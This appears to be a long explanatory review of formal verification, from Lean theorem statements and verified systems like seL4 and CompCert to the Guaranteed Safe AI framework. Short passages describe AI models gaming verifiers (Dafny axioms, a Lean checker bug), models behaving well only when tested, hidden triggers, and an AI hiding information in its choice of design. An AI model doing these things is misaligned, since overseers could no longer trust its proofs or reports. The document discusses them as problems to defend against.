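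1. The correct statement for even numbers n from 6 upwards is that there are primes p and q with p + q = n.
2. In effect, Karazoupis replaced the equation with (p + q) − n = 0. On paper this means the same thing.
3. Lean's subtraction for whole numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The new equation therefore requires only that p + q is no greater than n.
4. Take p = q = 3 every time. Since 6 is never greater than n, the proof is finished.

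For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0 and the condition holds, though 3 + 3 is not 20. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equals only one of them, 6.

A misstatement that is false does less damage than one that is easier to prove than the real theorem, because a false statement can't be proved. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's last theorem stated for all whole numbers. Lean counts 0 as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

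A reader who knows Lean can check a one-line statement quickly, and in the Fermat run a program confirmed that the goal matched Mathlib's own version. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Sometimes the formal statement is plainly not the intended theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily assume so.

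Even experts make these mistakes often. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without proofs. The seven of them, including Buzzard, reviewed every statement in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven others, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Within seven weeks of the release, one AI system had proved 40 of the 50, so stating these theorems in Lean took longer than proving them.

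AI provers can help find such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of mostly open problems in Lean, which AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove. When people inspect its successes, they mainly find misstated problems. By October 2026 the maintainers had merged 511 corrections into the collection of 3,604 statements.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often AI models make such errors, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 198 of them into code that Lean accepted as well formed. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these translations, or 27%, differed in meaning from the originals. Newer models do far better. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, an AI judge rejected 54 of their translations, but a review found only four real errors among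 those. However, that review also relied on AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and textbook statements are much easier to translate than research theorems.

The errors also follow patterns. Agents usually revise their code until Lean accepts it, which can push a translation away from the original. Zhang and colleagues found that this feedback produced most of their agent's gain in well-formed code, but nearly half of the gain was translations that failed the test of meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged 2% of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, but nearly 19% when it was wrong, often because the system had silently repaired the mistake that a check should catch.

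A similar worry applies to whole proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two do not correspond, so the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, whichever argument Lean checked. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this worst-case result gives no error rate.

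Nobody can yet even state much of current mathematics in a formal language. Browning and colleagues read 207 papers before choosing their 50, and judged that for 30 of them, defining the terms in the main theorem would be a major research project.

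## Program verification and the systems it produced

Proofs about programs are almost as old as electronic computers. McCarthy's *The very idea of program verification* (1989) traces them to Turing (in 1948) and von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. Two decades later, Hoare gave the subject a notation and an ambitious aim, which was to establish the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware "with mathematical certainty". Users could then predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The passage appears near the top of *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a reading list from Philosophy of Computer Science that consists largely of the argument that followed.

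### Proofs as social processes

Ten years after Hoare's paper, nobody had verified a working system of substantial size. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that nobody would ever verify one.

De Millo and colleagues begin with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A matematician tries a proof out on colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Formal logic plays almost no part in this process. De Millo and colleagues thought *Principia* had shown that mathematicians could formalize ordinary proofs in principle but not in practice.

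Program verifications are long, shallow and dull, so people don't discuss and check them as they do mathematical proofs. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would sketch that proof on a napkin for a friend, so people could only take it on faith. The group also doubted that anyone could build such a verifier, since the formal proofs of even simple statements can be impossibly long.

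Their other objections do not depend on readers. Requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other is informal, and no proof can cover it. When a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification to match the other, so the two are no longer independent checks. Specifications for production systems are also very different from those for textbook algorithms. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and such rules change constantly.

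De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program before running it.

Some practitioners were delighted. Pomerantz (1979), who managed business computing, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* for the first article he had enjoyed since 1973. He said it had explained why he should not look for correctness proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also sent a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on that letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered only a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a completely unrealistic kind of verification that only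 naive enthusiasts wanted. He adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few such enthusiasts.

The argument about readers turned out to be wrong. Once a trusted kernel has checked a proof, people need to understand only the theorem and what it assumes. The objections about requirements and specifications concern a conceptual limit that better proof checkers do not remove.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

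The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). Deduction can establish an algorithm's properties because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and deduction alone cannot establish what a physical object will do. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

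Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blaming the journal's editors for printing it. They said that verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee and had often described the limits of their proofs. They also complained that Fetzer had ignored work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware.

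Fetzer called his critics "The Gang of Ten" and answered that Hoare, at least, had promised certainty. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. The journal's editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

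The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. The ten researchers did not claim that a proof covers a physical machine, and Fetzer did not claim that verification is useless. Hoare made an exception for unreliable electronics, which is part of what Fetzer wanted, though he still promised mathematical certainty about hardware. Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge and does not help anyone decide how much to rely on a particular proof.

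Brian Hayes observed in *American Scientist* (2002) that smaller obstacles usually stop a proof long before Fetzer's does. He was reviewing *Mechanizing Proof*, a history of these disputes by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Hayes's example is the program statement `x = y + 1`, which gives x the value of y + 1. In some languages, x and y can be two names for the same place in memory. If that place contains 4, the statement changes it to 5, so x and y are both 5 and the equation x = y + 1 is false. Anyone proving something about the program has to rule this out wherever it could happen.

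Hayes also retells the book's opening story, in which a new American air-defence computer mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. A correctness proof would not have prevented this unless someone had thought to account for the moon in the specification.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. John Cullyer's team of three at the Ministry of Defence's radar research establishment in Malvern was already designing a microprocessor to meet that standard. They called it VIPER, for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how the chip's advertised proof led to a lawsuit.

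The methods of the 1980s could not directly prove that thousands of logic gates carry out every instruction correctly, so the team described VIPER at four levels. Level A gives the effect of each instruction on the chip's registers and memory. Level B adds the steps in carrying out an instruction, level C the chip's main components, and level D the individual gates. A chain of proofs from A to D would show that the gates do what the instructions require. The table shows the state of that chain when Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed it for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

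| Link | What existed |
|---|---|
| A to B | A machine-checked proof, which the rest of the chain did not use |
| A to C | An unfinished proof of more than 7 million steps |
| C to D | Simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns, and no proof that these cover every case |

Cullyer had proved the link from A to B by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn, a verification researcher at the University of Cambridge, then spent six months on a machine-checked version with over a million steps, and found mistakes in level B, such as checking the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one the chip had just fetched. So Cullyer's proof was wrong, and nobody had noticed by reading it, just as Ackermann's colleagues in Göttingen had missed the error in his. The chips did not have this fault, because the team had written level B only for the proof.

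Cohn next tried to connect level A directly to level C but stopped, partly because nobody had yet developed the necessary library of theorems about rows of bits. To add two 32-bit numbers, for instance, level A shortens a 34-bit result to 32 bits, while level C shortens a 33-bit result. The answers obviously agree, but a machine-checked proof needs a theorem to establish this. Money was also limited, and Cohn did not think the research value justified the work.

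The Malvern team used simulation for the link from C to D. An input pattern could leave some inputs unspecified, so one pattern covered many cases. This worked for small circuits, but the 32-bit arithmetic unit had far too many cases. The team simulated it as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices worked together.

Even a complete chain of proofs would have left gaps in the top-level specification, Level A. It did not define signed whole numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that VIPER's addition instruction adds −3 and 5 correctly. It also did not specify what happens when the memory fails to respond, although stopping in that situation was one of VIPER's safety features.

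The chip went on sale while this work was going on. The director of the Malvern establishment called it "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). Cohn worried that such language would give customers a false sense of security. Brock and Hunt concluded that the claims of formal verification "are unfounded". Cullyer had repeatedly written "agreed" in the margin of their draft, and John Kershaw, another member of the original team, wrote the foreword to their report. Kershaw accepted Fetzer's point that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device.

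In July 1990, Randell circulated a report that Teknis International Railroad Systems, the first commercial user of the VIPER chip, was threatening legal action (*Viper and its Formal Verification*, 1990). In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm licensed to sell software for VIPER, issued a writ against the Ministry of Defence. It alleged that the ministry had negligently misrepresented the chip, whose design nobody had proved correct. The ministry denied this and required £75,000 as security for its legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and went into liquidation before the case reached court. The case came close to fulfilling a 1987 prediction by MacKenzie and two colleagues that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof.

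The problem with VIPER was that its sellers advertised a theorem before anyone had finished proving it. Nobody found a design error in the chips. VIPER might well have failed commercially anyway, because it was slow and simple, and customers preferred established processors whose bugs they already knew. Despite this episode, the ministry issued a standard in April 1991 that favoured fully formal proof for the most critical software.

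### seL4

In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with a complete proof of correctness, thirty years after De Millo and colleagues had called such proofs impossible. The kernel controls how other programs use the processor and memory. The theorem is that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows, which implies, among other things, that it never crashes.

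According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed seL4, the system had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, with about 27 lines for every line of code it covers. People wrote it by hand, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. The group puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, of which about twelve went into verifying seL4 and much of the rest into reusable tools and libraries.

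De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would absorb a proof like this. It was too large for anyone on the team to keep in their head and too technical to check by hand with any confidence. The team relied on it anyway because Isabelle had checked it.

The seL4 proof still assumes that the assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct. At first it also assumed that the compiler was correct, as the paper *seL4* states, but the developers have since removed that assumption. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code. According to the blog microkerneldude, this guards against a faulty or sabotaged compiler, and against any difference between how the compiler's developers and seL4's developers understood the C language.

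Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4 enforces its rules about which program may access what. This partly answers the objection about informal requirements, because trying to prove that a specification has a desired property may reveal a mistake in it.

### CompCert and the Csmith study

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified with the proof assistant Coq. Their main theorem is that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program allows, provided the C program's behaviour is well defined. An ordinary compiler can introduce an error into a correct program, so a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled code.

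In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published the results of three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

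The faults that Csmith found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the program's text and was unverified at the time. Another involved the model of the PowerPC processor. When a program needed a large block of working memory, CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the lowest it can hold is −32,768. The processor model omitted this limit, so the proof was valid even though the number did not fit. The assembler, the program that processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction.

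CompCert's developers fixed the front-end faults. The testers then reported, in a passage quoted on seL4's page about its proofs, that by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. They had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, but found none of these in CompCert. This is strong evidence for verification, because the same test found plenty of errors in compilers that far more people used and tested.

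### Attacking a helicopter

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme later took it as a model. The researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, according to DARPA (2025). Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that this division let every researcher work on the quadcopter, while only Boeing had access to the helicopter.

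A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles throughout the programme. They had the source code and design documents, and at the start they could take over the systems remotely. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts that in February 2017 Little Bird flew a routine mission near a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, without the safety pilot touching the controls. During the flight, the Red Team attacked the main mission computer with rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that they compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

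seL4 isolated the camera software from the software that flew the helicopter, so the camera software did not need its own correctness proof. A small proved component could therefore contain a larger, untrusted one. The proofs covered only the software and did not establish that the aircraft would stay in the air.

DARPA also says that nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but it paid for the work, and a failed attack shows only that one team did not find a way in. The engineers had also redesigned the system so that its parts were easier to separate. No one attacked a version with the new design but without the proofs, so the test does not establish how much of the improvement came from the proofs and how much from the redesign.

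### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington searched for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several computers even when messages go missing or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

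None of the 16 bugs found were in the verified protocols themselves. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that run the proof checker. In Verdi, for example, a server that restarts after a crash first reads a saved copy of its data. If the operating system could not open the file for any reason, the server assumed that no copy existed and carried on as if it had never stored anything. The proof assumed that the code reading the file would return the saved data.

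Most of the bugs were where verified and unverified code meet, so Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on these places. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Fetzer had argued that every proof about a real machine depends on assumptions. Fonseca's team found which assumptions fail in practice, and most of the failures were ordinary, fixable programming mistakes.

### Verified code written by AI

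Most software companies would never pay for a proof that takes 25 person-years for one small system. AI models are now changing how much work a proof takes, as they have in mathematics. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs meet them. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an ordinary-language description and nobody proves anything about it. Tegmark, who had argued for provably safe AI in 2023, was one of the researchers.

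The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The three collections contain different problems, so the percentages do not show how much harder one language is than another. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. On a narrower task in Dafny, where the program already exists and the model only has to get the prover to accept it, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These results are from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even so, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification is still rare in production systems.

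A success rate is informative only if the checker cannot be fooled. Dafny lets programmers mark a claim as an axiom, which it accepts without proof, or switch off verification for part of a program. These features are useful while a person is working on a proof, but a model can use them to pass a test. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) refers to AxDafny, a system that looks for such bypasses. AxDafny also rejects specifications that place no condition on the result, or only a trivially true one, and it uses a second AI model to look for other ways of cheating.

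Proofs in Lean have had a similar problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in the software around the kernel in older versions of Lean, which let one proof command report success when the kernel had not checked any theorem. At least three proofs that the developers of the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 counted as successes depended on this bug. Lean's community has since released a stricter evaluator, which accepts only a fixed set of axioms and bans commands that require trusting anything beyond the kernel.

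AI-written proofs are also finding real bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports one in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A routine copies bytes into an output buffer, first any left over from a partly used block of eight, then whole blocks, then the remainder. Suppose three bytes are left over:

1. The routine writes them to positions 0, 1 and 2.
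2. It should write the next whole block to positions 3 to 10, but it starts again from 0 and fills positions 0 to 7.
3. The first three bytes are now lost, and positions 8, 9 and 10 contain whatever was in memory before.

The AI agent could not complete the proof for this case. The failure exposed a bug in the code that the proof was meant to cover, so the agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line correction. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the routine's output with that of other implementations.

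Testing did even better in another project. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that the AI coding tool Claude Code helped to write and verify in Lean. One early bug affected remainders. To find the remainder when 17 is divided by 5, the compiled program computes the quotient, 3, and then 17 − 3 × 5 = 2. But the program could store the quotient in the register that held 17, and so compute 3 − 3 × 5 = −12. The proof would eventually have exposed the bug, but a test did so sooner and with less work.

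A proof could easily have missed another of the bugs. The compiler sometimes stored values in register x18, which Apple's macOS reserves for its own use. The proof's machine model covers the processor, where x18 is an ordinary register, but not the operating system, which imposes the restriction. After a test revealed the problem, the project added a separate check that keeps compiled programs from using x18 or two other reserved registers.

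## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The seL4 proof covers only what a program does inside a computer. The plan that Dalrymple and colleagues published in May 2024 is also meant to cover how an AI system affects the outside world, for example when it drives a car or balances a power grid. The 17 researchers, several of whom already had similar plans, call their family of methods guaranteed safe AI (GS AI).

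### The case against relying on tests

Developers currently look for unsafe behaviour by testing a system, often by having people try to provoke it, and then fix what they find. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) says that a car's camera with a resolution of 1000 by 600 pixels could produce 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different colour pictures, a number with more than four million digits.

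Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger that is as hard to find as a cryptographic key. A system that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only then.

Even a long record of good results supports only a limited conclusion. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37% chance of passing the test. It also holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a powerful AI system is likely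 to change its own surroundings.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" objects to relying on tests alone and offers civil engineering as the alternative. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers still test bridges, and tests could still supply part of the evidence that an AI system is safe.

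### The definition

Under Definition 3.1 in the paper, a GS AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
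3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

A world model is necessary because most safety rules are about outcomes. A verifier can analyze a car's control program alone to check that it never sends a steering command above some limit. To check that the car never hits anyone, the verifier also needs a description of how steering commands affect the car.

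An appendix gives a formal version. A policy π determines how likely the AI is to take each action, given what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. For a car, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability of a collision in the next hour under m. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range, such as below one in a million.

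In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber describe the arrangement as a gate. The AI proposes an action or a plan, the verifier checks it against the specification and the world model, and the proposal takes effect only if the risk is low enough. The world model is separate from any picture of the world inside the AI, so people can inspect it while the AI remains a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to write an understandable model of the world than to understand a capable AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. They accept that this will vary by domain.

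An AI might try to get a hidden message through the gate. If eight designs all meet the specification, for example, its choice among them can carry three bits of information to whoever reads the design. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few engineering problems have a unique solution, so Ammann also suggests a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

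### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The ranking for world models runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously enough |
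| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A causal model describes what affects what, so that people can work out what would change if the AI acted differently. A sound abstraction leaves out detail but covers everything the physical laws allow. It may also cover things that cannot happen, which makes the resulting guarantee more cautious but not false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, notes that such abstractions are still hard to construct. Level 5 suits a rule like "the output is a correctly sorted list", which does not depend on the surroundings. Level 5 is useless for preventing harm, since any action harms somebody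 in some conceivable world.

The paper classifies particular research proposals but does not state which of these levels count as GS AI. Level 0 plainly fails the definition, and level 1 has trouble meeting the third condition, because nobody can inspect a black-box simulator to see which effects it leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a learned world model is safe to rely on, because errors anywhere from the first observations to later updates can lead to unsafe decisions.

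One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and say that an accurate one would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. A car's world model might include only the assumption that a pedestrian moves at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, with no probabilities or explanation of why people cross roads. Two seconds later the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres, and the verifier must show that the car's plan is safe for every one of those positions.

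The same method works for other things that are hard to predict. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without being exact, and that is enough if the specification only forbids reaching 60. But larger sets of possible outcomes allow fewer actions. If the pedestrian might move at 10 metres per second, the car may have to stop whenever anyone is in sight.

### Eight levels of specification

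| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Specifications written by AI from parts that people have audited |
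| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalize |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

Engineers already write level 3 specifications, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a certain region. The paper again sets no cut-off, although a system without a specification cannot meet the definition.

The difficulty grows as systems become more general. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a very detailed world model to predict the advice's effects. If the rule instead forbids advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, it requires a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the proxy may find harmful ones.

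The paper's appendix defines an event as harmful if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose we rate outcomes from 0 to 1 and set the default for an ordinary evening at home at 0.8. A household robot drops a pan on its owner's foot, which brings the evening down to 0.5. If it had held on to the pan, the evening would have stayed at 0.8, so dropping it was harmful. A robot that leaves the evening at 0.8 when it could have raised it to 0.9 by baking a cake causes no harm, because 0.8 is not below the default. The definition gives sensible results here, but someone has to choose the default and rate the outcomes for each situation. Dalrymple and colleagues present it only as a starting point.

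### Eleven levels of verifier

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | An automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | The same search, guided also by the system's internal states |
| 6 | A method that would eventually cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
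| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They add that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since a short trusted checker can replace the human reader.

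Definition 3.1 nevertheless allows three kinds of guarantee, because a full proof is often out of reach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example of each. A proof might show that two subsystems never operate at the same time. A sound bound might show that the chance of a component exceeding 15 °C is at most 1%. An asymptotic estimate might currently put that chance at 1%, with a proof only that the estimate would become correct if the computation ran long enough.

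The third kind is much weaker. Suppose a system has a million possible inputs and exactly one is dangerous. A tester who tries them in random order without repeats is certain to find it eventually, which is a level 6 guarantee. After 10,000 inputs, the tester will probably have found nothing, and the estimated danger will be zero. A level 8 verifier would also report that 99% of the inputs remain untested. A level 9 verifier would have to prove something about all million. Ammann places asymptotic estimates at levels 6 and 7, below the cut-off, although the definition allows them. So a system can count as "guaranteed safe" under the definition without having what the same paper calls a strong guarantee.

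### A self-driving car

One of the paper's examples is autonomous driving, where the specification is a "rulebook", a ranked set of formal rules. In the podcast, Goldhaber mentions that a car should almost never cross a double yellow line but may need to do so to avoid hitting a person. A rulebook handles this by ranking the rule about people above the rule about lines.

The world model is a set of scenarios, such as a motorway in daylight, with models of the car's other components, the other road users, the layout and the weather. Experts write some of these models, and others are learned from data. While the car drives, monitors check that the car is still in one of the scenarios. If it isn't, a backup system takes over, with a shorter list of rules and fewer assumptions about the surroundings.

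The verifier then has to show that the car follows the rules in the scenarios. Control engineers have a standard tool for this, called a barrier certificate, which a very small case can illustrate. A car approaches a parked lorry at one of the speeds 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres per second. Each second the controller can raise the speed by 5, keep it or lower it by 5, and the car then travels for one second at the new speed. Braking from 20 takes it another 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres. Let s(v) be this stopping distance from speed v, so that s(20) = 30, s(15) = 15, s(10) = 5, and s(5) and s(0) are both 0. If d is the gap to the lorry in metres, define

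B = s(v) − d.

*Control Closure Certificates* (2025) lists three conditions for such a function:

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state. If the car starts at 20 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres, B = 30 − 100 = −70.
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state. A collision means that d is negative, and s(v) is never negative, so B is positive.
3. From any state where B is at most 0, some action keeps it at most 0. Braking from speed v moves the car v − 5 metres closer to the lorry and shortens the stopping distance by v − 5 metres, so B stays the same. A stationary car can stay where it is.

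So there is a controller that never hits the lorry, however long it runs. B serves the same purpose as the equation in Hoare's division program, which stays true on every pass through the loop.

The controller can let any kind of AI drive, and the check intervenes only when a proposal would make B positive. With a gap of 40 metres and a speed of 20, B is −10. If the AI proposes to stay at 20, the gap would shrink to 20 metres and B would rise to 10, so the check rejects the proposal. The car brakes to 15 instead, which leaves a gap of 25 metres and keeps B at −10. The AI itself is unverified, and the check only has to calculate B one step ahead.

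When time runs continuously, the third condition in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) is instead that B must be falling wherever it equals 0, so that it can never pass from negative to positive. Finding a suitable function is the hard part for realistic cars and roads. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out that failing to find one does not show the system is unsafe.

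Lyapunov functions, a related and older tool, show that a system settles down. Suppose that every second a cruise control halves the difference x between the car's speed and the target. The function V = x² falls at every step, for example from 16 to 4 to 1, so the speed approaches the target. V also supplies barriers, as *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) explains. If V starts at 16, it never exceeds 16, so the speed never differs from the target by more than 4. But *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that the Lyapunov condition is stricter than safety requires. If any difference up to 4 is safe, a car could safely drift from a difference of 1 to 3, but the Lyapunov condition forbids it.

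### Dividing the proof into parts

The barrier argument assumed that the controller knows the gap. In a real car, a neural network estimates it from camera images. Assume-guarantee reasoning separates the two problems. In the notation of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The simplest rule has two premises:

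- ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: with M₁ as a part, the system has property P if A holds.
- ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: M₂ makes A hold, with no further assumptions.

Together they imply that the system made of M₁ and M₂ has property P.

For the car, M₁ is the controller, brakes and engine, M₂ is the camera and its network, and P is the property that the car never hits the lorry. A is the condition that the estimated gap is never more than 10 metres too large. The controller subtracts 10 metres from every estimate before it computes B, so if A holds, it never overestimates the gap. The car may brake earlier than necessary, but the barrier argument still works, and this proves the first premise without reference to how the network functions.

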